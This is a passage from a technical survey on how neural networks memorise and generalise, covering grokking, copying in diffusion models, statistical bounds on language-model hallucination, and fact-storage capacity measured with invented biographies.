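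With 7.2 conclusions in the training set for each of these facts, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on the test conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%. It approached perfect test accuracy only after about 50 times as many steps. With 18 conclusions per fact, it reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. When the researchers held this ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the lag between fitting the training data and doing well on the test stayed about the same number of epochs. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its size.

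Circuit efficiency can explain this. At a ratio of 7.2 conclusions per fact, a memorising circuit has to store 38,000 facts and 273,600 conclusions, or 311,600 items. The generalising circuit looks up the first fact in the model's lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. At a ratio of 18, the memorising circuit has to store 722,000 items, while the generalising circuit still needs at most 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of items both circuits store, so their relative efficiency stays the same.

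However, a higher ratio also meant that the model saw more of the possible conclusions. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible conclusions and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of this coverage, and the coverage explanation fits Power and colleagues' finding that training on a larger share of the table shortens the delay.

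Even after two million steps, the model also failed completely on conclusions from the remaining 5% of facts, which it had only seen individually, because training had not required it to store a second copy of them in its upper layers. It succeeded with such facts when the task was to compare two entities. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the ratio to real-world questions that require several facts, and gives thresholds of about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation.

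*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data a two-step task needs. Two symbols determine a hidden intermediate result, which together with a third symbol determines the answer. Both steps use random tables, so there is no arithmetic to discover. The model can learn only that two pairs of symbols are interchangeable, by seeing that they give the same answer when combined with the same third symbol.

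If a learner needs to see k such matches before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, the number of examples it needs for n symbols grows roughly as

N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for one match, 2.25 for two, and approaches 2.5 as k increases. In experiments with GPT-2 models, it was 2.13 at 68 million parameters, 2.26 at 96 million and 2.28 at 1.5 billion, so making the model more than 20 times larger did not reduce the exponent. At 2.26, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data. This is consistent with the 2024 result, where each entity had a fixed number of facts and the possible conclusions therefore grew in proportion to the number of entities. Here, the possible questions grow with the cube of the number of symbols.

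Training the models to write down the intermediate result reduced the exponent for three-step tasks from 2.58 to 1.76. Models had more trouble generalising when one of the first two symbols also affected the second step directly. Under the standard training schedule, they failed to generalise fully even with about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible examples, and scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters made little difference.

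### Does grokking happen in large language models?

These experiments train models on narrow tasks for many epochs, often with weight decay, whereas large language models train on a vast mixture of text, most of it only once or a few times. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of grokking in real-world applications, but that the phenomenon is still useful for testing broader theories of learning.

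Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in its pretraining. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. Different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no general jump from memorising to generalising.

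Low loss is a poor measure of memorisation here because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model may predict a passage accurately before training on it, which is generalisation by the usual definition. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add that the OLMoE study fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone.

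Muckatira and colleagues instead followed models of 35 million to 130 million parameters through their first 2,000 training steps. At each stage they checked whether a model preferred grammatical phrases such as "this sketch" to ungrammatical ones such as "this sketches". On five kinds of grammar, models reached 80% accuracy sooner when the phrase occurred in the training text than when it didn't, usually by a few hundred steps. Dividing the examples at random didn't produce such lags. But phrases that occur in the text may also contain more common words, which could make them easier. The researchers had also selected kinds of grammar in which they could measure a transition, and the models may have met the same grammatical rule in other phrases.

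Huang and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They mixed modular addition into the ordinary pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models grokked it, and only when the problems appeared frequently. Grokking can therefore happen during language-model pretraining, but these models still saw the same small table over and over. At about a thousand problems per batch, the highest rate the paper describes, each of the 5,000 training problems would appear some 10,000 times in 50,000 steps.

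Varma and colleagues' theory suggests why a sudden change is less likely for language as a whole. In modular addition, a model can fit the data with an inefficient circuit that develops quickly or an efficient one that develops slowly, with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these vary widely in how quickly they develop and how efficient they are.

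## Image generators: from new pictures to copies

Image generators tend to produce new pictures early in training, then copies of their training pictures if training continues for long enough. This is the reverse of the order seen in grokking.

These generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, from a trace to enough to erase the picture, and the model predicts what noise was added. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean picture is left.

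A noisy picture could have come from many clean ones. The prediction with the lowest average error is the average of those clean pictures, weighted by how likely each is. For a training set of n pictures x₁ to xₙ, this gives

prediction(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy picture, σ is the amount of noise and ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between y and a training picture. Suppose each picture is a single number and the training set contains only 0 and 10. For a noisy value of 6, the best prediction is 5.25 when σ is 10, 9.24 when σ is 2, and almost exactly 10 when σ is 1. As the noise shrinks, the prediction approaches the nearest training picture, so a model that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce that set. If real pictures were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the right prediction for 6 with little noise would be about 6. A model that had learned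 this would have a higher training loss than one that copies its training pictures.

### Copies, repeated inventions and new pictures

In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) studied what happens as the training set grows. For each of four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and the church photographs in LSUN-Church, Pham trained 38 diffusion models on sets ranging from two pictures to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on. Pham counted a generated picture as memorised if it closely matched a training picture, and as spurious if it closely matched another generated picture but no training picture. Pictures that had no close match counted as generalised.

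The term "spurious" here comes from research on Hopfield networks and is unrelated to spurious correlations. Hopfield networks store patterns and recover them from damaged versions. When such a network holds too many patterns, it also settles into stable states that match none of them, and many of these are mixtures of stored patterns. Pham stresses that a diffusion model's spurious pictures need not be mixtures, although some look like odd combinations. One model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly drew a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

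Models trained on small sets generated almost nothing but copies. As the sets grew, generalised pictures gradually replaced the copies. Spurious pictures were most common at intermediate sizes, but peaked at only about 4% of the output on CIFAR-10. That share depends on how many pictures the model generates, because a larger output contains more matches. When Pham generated twice as many, it rose to about 6%. Pham also added noise to generated pictures and used the models to restore them. The models could recover memorised and spurious pictures from more noise than they could generalised ones, which suggests that both act as fixed targets.

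The same sequence appeared in a test simple enough to plot, where the training examples were points on a circle. A model trained on two points generated only those points. With nine, it also became more likely to generate points in some places where there was no training point. With 1,000, it generated points all along the circle.

These categories measure novelty, not quality, so a bad picture that resembles nothing else counts as generalised. Pham also set the distance thresholds by hand.

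Wider models, which have more channels in each layer, went on copying at larger training sets:

| Collection | Initial width | Parameters | Training pictures at the spurious peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 8.9 million | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 35.7 million | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 64 | 27.4 million | 4,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 128 | 109.7 million | 6,086 |

Pham attributes the shift to greater capacity. But if capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the peak should have moved by a factor of four, and it moved by only 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 for the churches. All models for a given dataset also trained for the same number of steps, so some may have stopped copying because they had too little training rather than too little capacity.

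### The window before copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits of celebrities and examined the output at many points during training. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

A model with 4 million parameters produced good pictures after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 × n steps, so it came later for larger sets. Doubling the model's width, which roughly quadrupled its parameters, halved both times. These rules give the following windows for two dataset sizes:

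| Training pictures | Width | Good pictures from step | Copies from step | Length of safe window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 32 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,900,000 steps |
| 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,450,000 steps |

After a million training steps, a model of either width would be copying from the set of 1,000 pictures but not from the set of 10,000. With fewer than about 333 training pictures, the model starts copying before it can generate good pictures, so at no point in training is its output both good and free of copying.

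If a model twice as wide starts copying in half the time, as the rules imply, it should be able to copy from sets twice as large in the same number of steps. Pham's results are close to this for CIFAR-10, where the factor was 2.3, but well below it for the churches, where it was 1.25.

Larger training sets delay copying even when each picture is shown equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues ran tests in which every step used the whole training set, so each picture got one exposure per step regardless of the size of the set. The start of copying was still proportional to n. Repetition therefore can't explain the delay, although in both of the width-32 examples, where the models processed 512 pictures per step, copying would begin after about 150,000 exposures per picture.

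Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear growth in other models, including MD4, which generates text and learns to fill in hidden characters instead of removing noise. They trained a 165-million-parameter version on 64 to 1,024 short sequences from text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. Its predictions for new text improved at first, then worsened as it began to copy. The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of sequences.

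The text model had far more capacity than it needed to memorise its data. The largest training set had 262,144 characters from an alphabet of 27, so it held at most 1.2 million bits. The model could store about 590 million bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. It still generalised before it memorised, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason it generalised first.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces. Early in training, the models generated nearly identical pictures when they started from the same noise. Their pictures diverged once each model began copying its own training set. Before that point, the models must have learned features that the two sets shared.

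The figure of 300 steps per picture is not universal. Favero and colleagues also trained models with about 500 million parameters on CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, about 1% of the pictures from the model trained on 16,384 images were copies, so copying had begun within 16 steps per training picture. Bonnaire and colleagues report that Adam, the training procedure most developers use, reaches both stages in far fewer steps than the simpler procedure they used for their main results. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a larger model also memorised faster. A model of width 4,096 memorised over 95% of its data within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000.

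*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) argues that large commercial-scale training runs rarely produce copies because they end too soon. Arithmetic supports this, since even at 16 steps per picture, training on 100 million pictures would take 1.6 billion steps before copying began, although that extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. Still, Bonnaire and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used generators, reproduce some of their training pictures. Individual pictures can be copied even if the training set as a whole is not, and pictures that occur many times may be at particular risk, as repeated passages are in language models.

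### Why longer training leads to copies

We can split what a diffusion model learns into a general part and an individual part. The general part would be much the same whichever large sample of faces the model was trained on. The individual part pulls a slightly noisy picture towards the nearest training picture. In the example with numbers, the general part predicts 6 and the individual part moves the prediction to 10.

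Favero and colleagues analysed a simplified model that learns each component of the solution at its own speed λ, in a time of roughly 1/λ. For the general features, λ doesn't depend on the number of training pictures, n. The pull towards one training picture matters only for noisy versions of that picture, which make up 1/n of the training data, so the λ for this pull is proportional to 1/n and the time needed to learn it is proportional to n.

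In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace the slow components to the model seeing each picture many times with different noise. In their analysis, these components don't exist if each picture comes with only one noise pattern. The mathematics applies to extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, but they found the same division into fast and slow components in ordinary image networks. Adding a penalty aimed at the slow components suppressed memorisation, which is good evidence that those components cause the copying.

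This explains why diffusion models generalise first and copy later, the reverse of grokking. In modular arithmetic, the rule is slower to learn than the memorised table but has the lower total loss. In a diffusion model, the general features are quicker to learn, but copying has the lower loss because stored pictures predict the training set better than any general knowledge of faces can. Longer training lowers the loss in both cases, which leads to the rule in arithmetic and to copies in image generation. However, Bonnaire and colleagues expect that a model will never start copying, however long it trains, if its training set is too large for it to represent in full.

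### Correct symbols in the wrong combination

A model whose training stops before it starts copying may still have learned only some of what it should. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 1,024 strings from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules, although they estimated that learning all five would take about 10,000 strings. The model learned the lower levels, which govern symbols close to each other. At the top two levels, its errors became rare only when it began to copy. It could not produce strings that were both new and fully correct at any point in training.

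Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, found a similar failure in pictures. Each training picture showed four handwritten digits in a square, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. They held back 200 of the 670 combinations that fit this rule and used the rest to train a U-Net (the type of network used in most of the experiments above) and a transformer.

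Both networks soon drew clear digits, but most of their early pictures broke the rule. By the end, 20.6% of the U-Net's pictures and about 90% of the transformer's obeyed it, but almost all the correct pictures repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% showed a new valid combination, whereas four random digits would form one of the 200 held-back combinations 2% of the time. The transformer's high score therefore reflects memorisation, and neither network learned to add.

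Lu and colleagues call the cause local generation bias, meaning that the networks generate each symbol mostly from the noise in its own part of the picture. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a network's response in one region depends on the input in that region. The U-Net's score stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's score also started high but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, as its accuracy rose.

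The bias is strongest when pairs of symbols carry little information about each other. In another test, the pictures showed rows of 16 brackets, always with an even number of left brackets. Any 15 brackets determine the last one, but 14 don't help to predict either of the other two. Throughout training, only half of the U-Net's rows followed this rule, no better than chance. Pairs of digits are also nearly independent, although any three digits determine the fourth. Identifying one digit takes about 3.3 bits, and knowing one other digit in the picture provides only about 0.09 bits.

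Lu and colleagues also proved that, for a small network and rules of this kind, early training pushes the network towards treating each symbol separately. Once the network treats the symbols completely separately, training no longer pushes it to take the other symbols into account.

Stronger correlations between symbols made a rule easier to learn. The U-Net learned to draw new rows of properly nested brackets, such as "(()())", even though that rule looks more complicated than counting left brackets. In a properly nested row, the first bracket must open and the last must close, so individual positions already provide clues.

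Real writing contains many such clues, but they did not prevent the problem when Lu and colleagues trained a generator on pictures of 1,000 common English words. The generator first drew blurred shapes, then clear letters in meaningless sequences, and finally copies of the training words.

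## Birthdays: facts that no pattern predicts

The image generators that Lu and colleagues trained failed to learn rules that determine the last digit or bracket. Birthdays follow no such rule, so a model can't work out the birthday of someone its training data never mention, and the sensible answer is "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

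False statements in the training data can cause such errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even if every statement it learns from is true.

### From generating to judging

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from error-free training data. But both are poor at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards good prediction. The proof therefore has to show that a model can't predict text well without also generating errors. It does this by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

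Suppose there are 1,000 people, and text mentions their birthdays equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements of the form "X was born on this date" and 364,000 false ones. Call the two sets V and E. In the "Is it valid?" test, half the examples are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in real text, and half are false statements picked at random with equal chances. Any language model can take this test. If its probability of generating a statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, the answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is

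error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is its share of wrong answers on the test. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each false one, here 1/364. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

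The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

The classifier can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. A calibrated model must give about b of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to false statements. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

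Now suppose the model has learned 800 of the 1,000 birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. The probability of each statement about those 200 people falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because 20% of the model's answers are about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and 364 out of 365 of those answers are wrong.

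### Counting people mentioned once

In practice nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from the training data, but we can estimate how often they would come up with the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn will be one that the sample doesn't contain, as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If we remove one mention from the sample and treat it as the next draw, it is new only if that person was mentioned once.

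Suppose a text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays:

| People | Mentions of each | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Of the 1,000 mentions, 200 are of people mentioned only once, so about 20% of further mentions should be of people who are not in this text. The estimate uses the 200 people's share of mentions, not their share of the people mentioned, which is 57%.

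In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues connect this estimate to the theorem. Training can't depend on dates missing from the training data, so we can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random afterwards. On questions about those people, any classifier will be wrong half the time on average. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two in the theorem doubles this bound to the whole missing mass. A calibrated pretrained model should thus hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

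A calibrated model can still get those particular facts right. The supplement describes one that remembers every birthday it has seen, including those mentioned once, and guesses only for people it has never seen. Its error rate almost equals the bound, so no proof could raise the bound by much. Real models usually have to see a fact many more times to learn it, so they make more errors.

The exact statement includes a correction for the number of mentions, N. With 99% probability,

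error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of single mentions. For the 1,000 mentions in the table, the correction is larger than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same proportions and δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million mentions and 18.0% for a hundred million.

### When more data helps

More data lowers the bound if it repeats facts, but not if it brings in enough new ones that appear only once. The text in the example could double in size in several ways:

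| Added text | Total mentions | People mentioned once | Share of single mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 mentions of the same people, including 150 of the 200 | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 mentions, including 200 new people mentioned once and none of the earlier 200 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| 1,000 new people mentioned once each | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

In the last case the bound covers far more obscure people, because it applies to questions with the same mix of people as the training text. The model hasn't become worse at the birthdays it already knew. Duplicating the old text wouldn't help either. Nobody would be counted as mentioned only once, but the same people would still be missing, and Good-Turing works only if the mentions are independent.

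Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound, without questions or "I don't know" answers. They observe that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The bound can still fall, because it depends on the share of all mentions that these entities account for. If the number of mentions grows a hundredfold while the number of people mentioned grows tenfold, and half of those people still appear only once, that share falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

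Country capitals appear repeatedly in training data, so none is mentioned only once and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Models rarely get capitals wrong, even though no pattern links a country to its capital. They also make few spelling errors, but for a different reason. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen.

The theorem also covers errors where a pattern exists but the model can't represent it. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Language models also have trouble counting letters because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK,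 it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts.

The single-mention bound can't explain every hallucination, because models often invent references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places. Limited memory is another possible cause, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) bases a separate theory on it.

### Why calibration leads to errors

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This takes little skill, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is also calibrated. The theorem assumes even less, only that the model's probabilities match real text in total for all the statements above one threshold.

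Pretraining tends to produce this match. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which this adjustment would change the loss. So if a model can make the adjustment, its loss isn't at a minimum unless δ is zero.

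The 2026 theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as the training text does. Suppose all the text in the example gives dates, but the model answers "I don't know" to the 20% of questions it can't answer. The model becomes more reliable because its error rate drops to zero, but it predicts text less well. Its δ rises to 0.2, which reduces the bound to zero.

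Developers can make this trade in post-training, so the theorem doesn't show that finished chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. They reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, in which post-training increased the calibration error, and note that post-training also reduced hallucinations. But those charts use multiple-choice questions, so they measure a different kind of calibration from the theorem's.

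### Experiments with single mentions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, to test the relationship. The training data were 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts mentioned only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to only about 50%. The theory permits this slower rise because miscalibration grew as well. The exact relationship varied between models and data, so Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

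They then trained small versions of the language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In one run with the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This made the model less calibrated and cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its recall of facts stayed about the same, but without the repetition, recall kept improving. For GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

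These hallucination rates come from text that the models generated freely, so a model can lower its rate by generating the repeated biographies more often, even if it is no more accurate about the other people. Miao and Kearns mention this bias as a limitation.

Single mentions can also be useful if the missing facts aren't completely arbitrary. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared there in September 2025. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. The higher this share, the more of the new formulas the models found, and the same was true when the models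 predicted edits to DNA sequences. More varied training data can't fully explain this effect, because the effect also held when the number of different combinations stayed fixed.

On formulas from the same period as the training data, hallucinations and correct discoveries increased together. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the model being unable to tell which plausible candidates are true. If a fifth of the formulas it proposes are true, it will produce four false ones for every discovery. For birthdays, the same calculation gives 364 wrong dates for every correct one. When the models went through the reasoning examples in the second stage of training three or five times instead of once, the advantage of single mentions disappeared and the models became less calibrated.

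### Can a model avoid errors without calibration?

Making a model less calibrated doesn't prevent errors if it still answers questions about unknown people. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove this for the setting of Kalai and Vempala, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and very few are. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements gives most of it to false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few can't tell which are true. Any birthday it names for an unknown person has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, however confident the model is. More training data can't remove the errors as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements under these conditions.

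*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, ICLR 2025) shows, without assuming calibration, that a learner may fail even if all its training data are true and it only has to choose between two models. In the paper's construction, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model generates numbers from the lower half of this range, and the other from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is true, but only a scattering of numbers in the upper half are. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half the training examples come from each half of the range.

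If there are enough scattered truths, the training examples will probably contain no repeats. As with birthdays, the learner then lacks the repetition that would show which world the examples came from. In at least one of the worlds, the learner has more than a one in three chance of choosing the model that is practically always wrong, although the other model is always right. A larger training set would eventually contain repeats, which would reveal the half with the scattered truths. But for any size of training set, there are worlds with too many scattered truths for repeats to be likely.

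The result doesn't apply to a learner that is allowed to copy its training data, since copying produces no errors. Wu and colleagues also prove that a learner can avoid nearly all errors and still say new things if it knows enough in advance about which sets of facts are possible. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every combination. For birthdays this equals the number of people, because one statement about each person can be true or false independently of the others. The guarantee therefore requires data in proportion to the number of people, so it doesn't reduce the data needed for birthdays. The method is also too slow to use in practice.

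Other impossibility results come from computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't calculate. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for some sets of correct answers, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many questions. In reply, Suzuki, He and colleagues proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that enough good data and a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can together make up a tiny share of those people ask. For facts without a pattern, though, the data has to include nearly all the answers people will ask for. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that learn formal languages from examples and are allowed to go on making errors forever. It finds that some collections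 of languages are impossible to generate even if the program is allowed an arbitrarily high error rate.

### Why models still guess

A model can still say "I don't know" despite these results, but most tests give no credit for it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers choose and improve models partly by such scores, so they may end up rewarding guessing even after post-training has reduced it.

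The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. When told that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was therefore lower in the first test because it declined to answer questions, not because it had learned fewer facts.

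Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models usually declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

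## Invented biographies and rare tasks: how often something must appear

A model may not learn a person's birthday from one mention, or even from ten. To find out how many mentions a fact needs, researchers have to know how often it appears, but they can't count every sentence on the web that reveals someone's birthday. They therefore train models on biographies of invented people. A program picks each person's birthday, university and employer at random, so a model can reliably get them right only by storing them. The researchers also know how often each fact has appeared.

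### Two bits per parameter

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. The program that wrote the biographies had 50 sentence templates for each attribute. It chose new templates and a new order each time a person appeared, so each exposure usually showed the same facts in new wording.

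Random choices make the information easy to count. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and two pronouns, so each biography holds

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The city of work adds no information, because it depends only on the employer. A model also has to store which names exist. With 100,000 people and 160 million possible names, this takes about 10.6 bits per person, which brings the total for names and attributes to 5.8 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much of this information a model had stored by using the probabilities it gave to names and attributes, but not to the words around them.

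After 1,000 exposures per person, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything, so about 3.2 million parameters would be enough for the 100,000 people. After 100 exposures, models stored at most about one bit per parameter. Network design made little difference after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, networks built like GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as those built like the open models LLaMA and Mistral.

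Varying the wording of the biographies did not use up extra capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly less knowledge when each person had one fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times, than when the wording varied. They attribute this to the models also memorising sentence structure. In their earlier work, models trained on fixed biographies could complete those sentences but could hardly answer any questions about the same facts.

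Gan and colleagues describe experiments with real facts in which capacity also grew linearly with the number of parameters, and levelled off as the number of epochs rose. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate from the same experiments that storing the whole Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The two estimates cover different collections, and neither allows for the other text a language model has to learn.

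### The plateau before recall

A model needs about 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill its capacity, but a model with spare capacity can learn a fact from far fewer. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 44 million parameters, usually on 64,000 invented people. Each training step used 128 biographies, so each person appeared about 32 times in 16,000 steps. For each person, they kept 5 of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so a model that had memorised only the training sentences would fail the test.

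The models first learned which answers were possible, such as the names of the 800 cities. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that uses the frequency of each answer but has no information about any individual. They began to recall facts about particular people only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appeared half as often, so recall began after roughly the same number of exposures per person.

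During the plateau, a model develops the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where it predicts the attribute. Until these patterns exist, the corrections for wrong answers are spread across irrelevant words. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed its plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

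A model can develop these patterns on a small group of people and then use them for everyone else. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned the rarest people more slowly. Starting with a small group and then switching to the whole population worked better. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, this schedule reached 95% accuracy with an average of only 16 exposures per person. By the same calculation as above, these biographies hold about 9 million bits, a tenth of what the model could store at two bits per parameter.

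Zucchet and colleagues also tested models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best prediction for a stranger's birthplace gives all 800 cities equal probability. Soon after the models began to recall facts about people in the training data, they began to give confident wrong answers about strangers, and their loss on strangers rose above that of a model with no information about individuals.

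The bound on hallucination from single mentions holds even without this overconfidence, but overconfidence makes it harder to tell when a model should decline to answer. The models were still less confident about people they had not seen than about people they had, so their confidence remained partly informative.

### When other text competes

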